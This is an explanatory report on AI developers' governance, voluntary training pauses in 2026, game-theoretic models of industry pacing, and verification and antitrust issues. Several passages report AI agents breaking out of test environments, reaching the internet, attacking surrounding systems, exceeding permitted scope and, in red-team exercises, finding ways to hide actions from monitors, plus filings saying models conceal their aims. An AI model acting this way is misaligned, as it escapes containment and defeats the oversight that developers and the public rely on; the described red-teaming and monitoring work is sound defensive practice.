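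Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but it can replace directors until a majority is willing to dismiss him. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the trust's appointees have made up a majority of the board only since 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

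The remaining three directors are Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president), and one whom the company had not yet named in September. Ordinary shareholders vote on these seats, but a company called Founder LLC holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

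The founders' own shares add about 1.6% of the votes each, so all seven together control about 61%. The Class F share begins to lose its power once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The board would then divide into three groups elected in different years, so outsiders could not replace all the directors at one meeting.

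Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. The shares generally become ordinary voting stock if sold to an unrelated buyer. Even then, their votes would count toward the 49.9% that the founders can outvote.

Suppose the trust's four directors want to hold back a finished model and the other three want to launch it. If an ordinary majority is enough, the board votes four to three to wait. Public shareholders can't remove the four directors. The founders can't remove them with the Class F share alone and would have to act against the trust itself.

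Thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. For such votes, employees receive Class E stock, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch, a project that follows AI companies' safety practices, had criticised that power and noted that Anthropic had not published the details. The listing therefore appears to have moved the final say over the trust from investors to the founders and employees.

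People disagree about whether shareholders should be able to remove a guardian such as Anthropic's trust. AI Lab Watch saw little value in a trust that couldn't do anything shareholders disliked. Fried thinks the investors' power to abolish the trust made Anthropic's structure workable, because trustees who fear removal won't push a conflict as far as OpenAI's board did. If he is right, a removable trust can win small delays but not a long delay that investors strongly oppose.

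| Defence | What it can do | Who can override it | Known use to delay a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove all directors | Not investors; the attorneys general enforce its duties | None |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Halt a release | The Foundation's board chooses its members | OpenAI has not said |
| Anthropic's public benefit status | Protect directors who put safety first | Shareholders can sue, with little chance of success | Allowed delays but required none |
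| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors | Founders together with employees | None |
| Founders' Class F share | Outvote all other shareholders on ordinary matters | Nobody, while enough founders remain | None |
| Non-voting Class N shares | Keep Google and Amazon out of votes | The shares gain votes when sold to an outsider | None |

Anthropic has delayed work for safety, but its managers made the known decisions to do so. It put off the first stage of training a new base model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This delay in development happened before the listing, so it doesn't show how public shareholders would respond to another.

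The founders have also kept some influence over who joins the board. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from certain rules, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust still makes the final choice for its four seats. Thezvi thinks it looks like a good governance body but not one specialised in AI safety.

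### What Anthropic told investors about safety and speed

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also warned that its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Such warnings help preserve a company's freedom to act, because shareholders find it harder to sue over consequences the company warned them about.

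In other passages, Anthropic commits itself to speed. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. The company also called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the return on it was unclear. Earlier in September, Anthropic had disclosed that safety took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July, close to the 5% that Gan assumed in the racing model.

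Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models might act harmfully without human direction, and that they have become better at concealing their aims, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds a warning relevant to release dates, that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

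Readers disagree about how frank this disclosure is. Wang and Soni note that few if any other companies have told investors that their product could cause human extinction. Thezvi thinks Anthropic still understated the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most failures of control as ordinary engineering problems. Thezvi also thinks the company played down how much it would pay for safety in order to resemble a normal company. The number of pages doesn't show how frank the disclosure is, because lawyers add warnings to protect the company as well as to inform investors.

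Under the filing, according to thezvi, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company) on its own, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. When it launched Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic explained that the call for a slower pace concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, not the models it was then selling. An investor could therefore read the essay and the filing without expecting any near-term loss of sales.

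### Why OpenAI waited and Anthropic listed

Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not list until it could make confident safety decisions, and called a listing that year "ill-advised". His case was reasonable, because a listed company publishes results every quarter and its share price reacts to bad news within minutes. A private company that postpones a model can first explain itself to a few dozen large investors. Albergotti (2026), in *The real reason not to IPO*, recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic both began much like research laboratories, with no Wall Street analysts to satisfy.

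Sceptics can point to less noble reasons for waiting until 2027. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue, which would have made it look weak beside Anthropic. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI also planned to see how the market received Anthropic first, and it could still raise money privately in the meantime. None of this proves that Altman was insincere, and OpenAI did cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. But because OpenAI still depended on private investors, staying private did not free it from investor pressure.

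Anthropic chose to list although it had enough money for the next year's computing bills. Its commitments for later years are far larger, and listing also gives employees and early investors a way to sell their shares. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that neither business nor political pressure would set the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes. The founders' control makes that promise more credible than it would be at an ordinary listed company, though nobody outside their circle can enforce it.

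David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the September warnings might be marketing before the two companies' listings. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Demand was still strong enough for the company to sell them above its price range.

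### Pressure from investors or the founders' own ambition

Protection from shareholder pressure slows a company only if its managers want to go slower than the shareholders do. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. None of these companies has been noticeably slow to develop AI, although outside shareholders couldn't have forced them to hurry.

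Anthropic's founders argue that making AI safer requires work on more powerful models. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* places the tension in this argument at the centre of the company's pitch to investors. Someone who believes the argument would want to build the next model quickly even without shareholders to satisfy. The belief may be sincere, but it is also convenient for the company because the same models bring in money.

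Founder control can also allow a company to overrule investors who want more caution. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns, according to The Straits Times. A pension fund that holds shares in many industries might prefer a slower launch to a disaster that damages all those industries. At Anthropic the fund could vote for a slower launch, but it would lose if four founders disagreed.

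Anthropic's behaviour after the listing may help separate the two motives. In September 2026 it still had to impress buyers, and it considered a new model partly to counter OpenAI before the sale. It now has the money, and the founders can't be outvoted. If it keeps releasing models at the same rate, pressure to raise capital becomes a weaker explanation, though the founders' ambition, competition for customers and the value of everyone's shares would remain possible explanations.

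## Voluntary pauses that were promised, made and abandoned

In March 2023, thousands of people asked every AI developer to stop training stronger models for six months, and no developer agreed. Later that year, Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each halted or delayed some work without a government order, mostly for a few weeks and after something had gone wrong.

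### The open letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked developers to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if developers didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

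Investment was encouraging faster development. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a fear of missing out in the months after ChatGPT's release, when Meta and Anthropic launched significant models and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. Musk, who had asked for a six-month pause, was planning his own AI company and announced xAI in July 2023, before the six months were over.

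The pause would have been much harder on OpenAI than on anyone else, because OpenAI had the only model at GPT-4's level and its rivals could have kept training until they caught up. That April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have met the letter's terms for a while without accepting them. But he did not present this as a response to the letter, so it is weak evidence that the letter slowed anyone down.

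### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have stronger safeguards in place if a model became able, for example, to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, the original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

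Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that version 3.0 dropped that wording when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

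| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate safeguards are not ready | Pause training and release | No duty to pause; report the overall risk and the reasons for continuing |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required, unless a rival was about to reach the same threshold without them | Recommended to the whole industry; Anthropic adopts them if others do or if it has a clear lead |
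| ASL-3 safeguards, in use since May 2025 | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Can fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |

The old promise always allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a less careful rival was enough to justify loosening them. Anthropic now starts from weaker requirements and may tighten them.

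Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, Anthropic had managed ASL-3 alone at a reasonable cost, but thought that one company might find the higher levels impossible. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

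One executive also cited competition, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The policy's version history records that on 10 February the company said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the most pressing risks of a model pursuing its own aims. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a more distant one, though the timing does not prove a motive.

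### The critics' reply

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, anticipated some of the anger at the change. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to it. One reader replied under the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was doing so. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal.

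The critics' more general objection is that if managers at any company can rewrite a safety commitment at the moment it would stop them, whether they pause depends on their opinion at the time. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

Williams and Freund were less severe. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest admission to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed new risk reports every three to six months, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But breaking a clear promise attracts more attention than publishing a report that explains why the company went ahead, so dropping the promise made it easier to release a dangerous model. Williams and Freund feared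 that other developers would weaken their own policies without adding the reports. They also argued that if only collective action can work, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. That left the decision to its managers, and they did pause within months.

### The pauses developers made in 2026

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Models often run code and use other software at this stage, so a very capable one can do damage before release.

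| Developer and period | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ended it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Its models broke into Hugging Face during a test | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Sales; smaller training runs |
| OpenAI, summer | The same break-in, and signs of rapid progress | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New security requirements in place | Smaller runs and safety tests |
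| OpenAI, August | Astra might have Critical hacking ability | Astra work that lacked the strictest security; parts of its release | 27 days from the warning to the first release | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | Sales of GPT-5.6; some Astra training |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Repairs after a search for weaknesses | Sales and new releases |
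| OpenAI, from September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permitted scope | Public release planned for October | Open-ended | OpenAI went on to GPT-6.2 | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models entered real companies' systems during tests | Outside hacking evaluations; riskier RL environments | Several weeks | Not disclosed | Sales of Claude |
| Anthropic, before its listing | Weak protection against theft of a model's weights | First stage of training a new base model | More than a month | Better protection | Sales of Claude |
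| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Advertising and other products |

Nearly all of these pauses were partial, and those with a known length lasted between 11 days and a little over a month. Most followed an incident or an alarming test result. Anthropic's delay to its base model is the main exception, because the company acted before any known theft of the weights. None of the pauses required a developer to withdraw a model that customers were already paying for.

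The table depends almost entirely on what the companies chose to disclose. Incidents can stay hidden for months. According to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), Google confirmed only in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May. Developers may also have made short pauses that nobody outside knows about.

### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

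After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It soon let them run code again under tighter restrictions, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that followed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold.

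The separate slowdown of Astra, which had no part in the break-in, began on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. Axios thought this might be the first time a developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking ability. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, so in this case a written threshold did affect the timetable. Eleven days later the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wanted stricter rules during training, but the decision also showed that a developer can change a rule that has just slowed it down.

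On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had Critical ability and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its defences, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes part of this improvement to several long-running research projects, so the delay can't explain all of it. The company also designed and ran the tests itself.

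Some of the burden remained after training resumed. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to monitor its models during training and internal use, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the monitoring system raises an alarm of the highest priority and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. These requirements are permanent, and in that respect closer to pacing than to a pause.

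OpenAI's rivals did not pause with it. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it too had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. In Anthropic's case, staff had accidentally given models internet access during tests, and the models had not broken out by themselves.

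### OpenAI's September pause and what followed

OpenAI's second training pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and ended on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. It had resumed RL training and the internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

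During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found several, through previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said no agent had found an easy way out that also hid its activity from the monitors. The company fixed the faults, blocked internet access and reported the software flaws to the developers. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the pause also benefited people outside the company.

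The pause therefore uncovered real dangers, but outsiders can't yet tell whether 11 days were enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

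OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the third day of its 11-day pause in training. Both models were already finished, so the pause did not prevent their sale. It was also too short for customers to notice a gap between one model and the next.

The company gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. It lost whatever that version would have earned, but it has since published a safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, so it did not abandon the line of models.

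### The call for pacing

Developers had begun to ask for a shared slowdown before most of these pauses. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The call came during the fortnight of flagship launches and listing filings that Stan described.

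In July, after the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international system able to slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a rapid, self-sustaining improvement of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

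Altman supported the petition and said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. This makes the petition weaker evidence of a staff revolt against management and stronger evidence that some managers wanted a common rule. "Pacing" was a milder word than "pause", and people could agree on it while meaning different things. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, took it to mean developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than adding a fixed delay.

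Amodei's essay of 12 September turned the idea into three steps. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate the pace of progress across the industry. Finally, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic undertook only the first step on its own. It could do this without slowing down, whereas the later steps depend on other companies and governments.

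The heads of the other developers answered differently:

- Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.
- Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's proposal.
- Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model as evidence that a company could act by itself.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor.

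Zuckerberg's example shows only that a company can postpone one release. The petitioners and Amodei were concerned with the speed of development across the industry, which a delayed release does not necessarily affect.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models ten days after the essay. Anthropic had limited its call to future systems, so nobody could yet tell whether it was following its own advice. In the 11 months to August, Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion of computing power, according to figures from The Information cited in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). A developer can use computing power for customers and safety research as well as for stronger models, but these contracts are still based on an expectation of fast growth.

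### How customers and investors reacted

Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some start-ups that buy from the two developers were uneasy. A start-up may design a product that works well only with the next generation of models, so even a promise of slower progress could upset its plans. Randall described a similar concern among financial advisers, many of whom had based business plans on AI tools continuing to improve.

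Customers do not appear to have punished OpenAI for pausing. In October, the month after its second pause, businesses' spending on its models grew faster than their spending on Anthropic's, according to the Ramp figures discussed earlier. That growth probably owes more to Astra and the cheaper GPT-6 models than to the pause, but it shows that a developer can briefly stop training without losing the customers of its existing products.

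AI shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, but Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would necessarily see the calls to slow down as bad news. He told CNBC that they would have to worry only if the companies gave up their listings, stopped using more computing power and stopped training models, which the companies were not saying they would do. Investors' later behaviour supports him. Both companies raised money on good terms in November, and OpenAI did so after two training pauses and a cancelled launch.

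If, as Luria's remark suggests, investors stayed calm because they expected the slowdown to be mild, their calm doesn't show how they would react to a long one.

### Nominal restraint or real sacrifice

Exame argues that AI developers have mostly talked about restraint without practising it. Banks preparing Anthropic's listing expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, and the magazine thinks the company can reach that only by quickly releasing ever more capable models. Cheaper open models could take customers from whichever developer slowed first. Exame wrote in September that none of the proposals for pacing changed these incentives, and that no company had offered to give up its lead while rivals advanced. Anthropic's change of policy fits this account well, because the company gave competition as a reason.

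OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence on the other side. In the ten weeks from the disclosure of the Hugging Face incident to the end of September, the company stopped important parts of its frontier training for a total of 25 days, more than half the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index.

OpenAI has not published what the delays cost, but a rough estimate is $600 million. This assumes that Astra would have added 20% to OpenAI's sales, as in the earlier illustration, and that all 27 days between the warning and the first release were lost. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, or $770 million a week. The true figure could be much lower, since the company would have spent some of that time on testing anyway, or higher if customers left for good. Either way, the loss would be substantial but too small to threaten the company.

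These pauses are compatible with the racing model described earlier, in which a developer facing competition delays only when waiting removes a great deal of danger. Fixing a hole in a test environment can meet that condition, because engineers can find and repair it in weeks and an accident would mostly harm the company that caused it. Nobody could promise that a few more weeks of research into whether future AI systems will share human aims would reduce danger as much. The racing model would therefore predict short pauses for security repairs and few long ones for alignment research, which is roughly what happened.

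A pause can also serve a developer's commercial interest. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a genuine effort and that more of its researchers would have left without one. Several senior safety staff had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's faster testing in 2025. A second break-in would also have worried customers and invited regulation. Because a pause can cost a developer money and still benefit its shareholders, it is hard to infer managers' motives from their decision to pause.

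Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from inside the company. In every case where the reason is known, the developer itself decided that its repairs were sufficient. OpenAI came closest to sacrificing a competitive position with its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a week after Anthropic had launched a cheaper and stronger Claude, but it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. No developer has yet held back its only competitive model for months while customers moved to a rival.

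## What would make a shared slowdown last

A slowdown would cost each developer far less if every developer joined, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. But each could still gain by speeding up in secret. Whether the slowdown lasted would therefore depend more on whether the others would notice, how they would respond and who could enforce a limit than on how many companies signed a pledge.

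### When two rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's racing model, developers would break a joint promise partly because each sets its research share only once, so nobody can retaliate against a cheat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that care only about profit instead choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), so each can respond to the other.

A safety level, which stands for the progress of safety research and of the institutions that must cope with AI, rises at a fixed speed. While the more capable company stays at or below it, nobody is in danger. Once that company goes above it, both face a disaster that would end their profits for good. Pacing in this model means advancing exactly as fast as the safety level. The simplest version needs four quantities:

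- g, the speed at which the safety level rises, between 0 and 1.
- λ, the hazard, or yearly rate of disaster while the leader is above the safety level.
- α, the yearly rate at which a company's profit grows because of its own progress at full speed.
- β, the yearly rate at which a rival's progress at full speed reduces that profit.

Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. If both race, their profits grow by α − β a year until disaster strikes. If both pace, profits grow by only g(α − β) a year, but there is no disaster. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and λ to the danger, so two companies that start level with the safety level do at least as well by pacing when

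λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose g is 0.5 and α − β is 10% a year. Profits then grow by 10% a year in a race and by 5% a year under pacing. Pacing is therefore better for both companies if the hazard is at least 5% a year. With a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%, joint pacing is worth 10 times a company's current annual profit, while joint racing is worth 7.7 times.

Two companies can both prefer pacing and still race. Suppose the leader is at the safety level and its rival will race regardless. The leader can avoid the hazard by pacing for a while, but it permanently gives up progress that would have added (1 − g)α a year to its profit. It therefore keeps racing unless λ exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 30% and β is 20%, this second threshold is 15% a year.

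| Hazard in the example | What can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing | Either company gains by racing forever, whatever the other does |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Above 15% a year | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does |

In the middle range, the same two companies with the same technology could end up in either a race or a lasting slowdown. They can sustain the slowdown if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after any breach. A public agreement could help here, even without penalties, by changing what each company expects the other to do. Below 5%, such an agreement would achieve nothing because each company would want to break it.

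Under the pacing arrangement, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance together. Investors who paid for a lead would lose it. If capability is already far above the safety level, the leader doesn't wait at all, because it would give up too much growth while the danger continued. A slowdown is therefore easier to start early.

Investment in safety research can also help. If it raised g from 0.5 to 0.8, the two thresholds in the example would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety progress happens by itself, at a speed both companies know. Real developers have to pay for it and disagree about how far it has come. A company that thinks its models are well below the safety level has no reason to slow down, however high the hazard above that level.

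### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breach only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, between building a capability and releasing it. A company that races undetected during this delay gains a lead of L(1 − g). With g at 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then start racing too, but it never catches up.

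Extending the example, with the same 15% discount rate, gives the longest delay at which pacing still holds:

| Hazard | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | About 6 months |
| 6% a year | About 1 year |
| 8% a year | About 3 years |

The profit figures are invented, so the delays are only illustrative. They show that secrecy does the most damage when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Above the upper threshold of 15%, pacing can last however long the delay is.

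### Evaluators, government tests and monitored chips

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy, because someone who works inside a company can see its models before release. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom US regulators station inside large banks. A developer can admit evaluators without its rivals' consent, which is why Anthropic could commit to doing so on its own.

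But evaluators shorten the delay only if rivals learn what they find. An evaluator who may not disclose a developer's progress can help the developer fix faults and still leave competitors as suspicious as before. A government could receive the evaluators' reports, as it does those of bank supervisors, and confirm to rivals only that each company was within an agreed limit, without passing on trade secrets.

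The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and has renewed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks for a month's access before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Testing a finished model a month before launch reveals little about how fast the company is working on the next one.

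Inspectors could instead monitor the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers an agreement that limits how much compute anyone may combine without supervision, and divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: checking that monitored data centres obey the limit, tracking newly made chips, and finding capacity that a country or company never declared. Most existing chips would come under supervision because their owners would declare them when joining the agreement. Hidden chips would matter only if their owner could combine enough of them to exceed the limit.

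Knowing where chips are isn't enough to know how they are being used. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is harder to separate safety research from research that makes models stronger, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Some research serves both purposes. Amazon and Google are well placed to monitor Anthropic's computing because they supply much of it, but they also own shares in the company and would lose sales if it bought less.

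Better methods could also let a developer make progress with less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check limits on the research itself. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors would have fairly few places and people to watch. That would change as AI systems took over more of the research. Companies could keep serving existing models under such limits, which would protect much of their current revenue.

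### When an agreement to slow down breaks competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or to cut output for its own sake, as illegal without looking at their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

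Holland & Knight think a court is unlikely to accept a safety motive as a defense for a slowdown it sees as a bare restriction of output. Joint funding of safety research would be much easier to defend if each company set its own timetable, but it would leave them all free to move as fast as they like. An agreement carries more legal risk the more directly it limits speed.

Common safety checkpoints fall between the two. Developers could agree that any model able to break into computer networks must pass certain tests before they develop it further. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies should have emphasised joint safety procedures and treated slower releases as a consequence, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that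 preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions that serve a legitimate joint project.

An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) sees an obstacle to that argument. Under a 1978 Supreme Court decision, judges arguably can't use a benefit such as public safety to excuse harm to competition. In that case, a society of professional engineers lost after defending its ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices led to unsafe work.

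A shared slowdown could also break European competition law. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could answer that they would be agreeing to more safety rather than less, but they would also be withholding better products, and a regulator would have to decide which mattered more.

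On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (The Korea Times, 2026). They allege that the companies' leaders agreed on a slowdown through their public statements of 12 September, and that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. To win, they will have to prove an agreement, and several executives endorsing the same essay on the same day may not amount to one.

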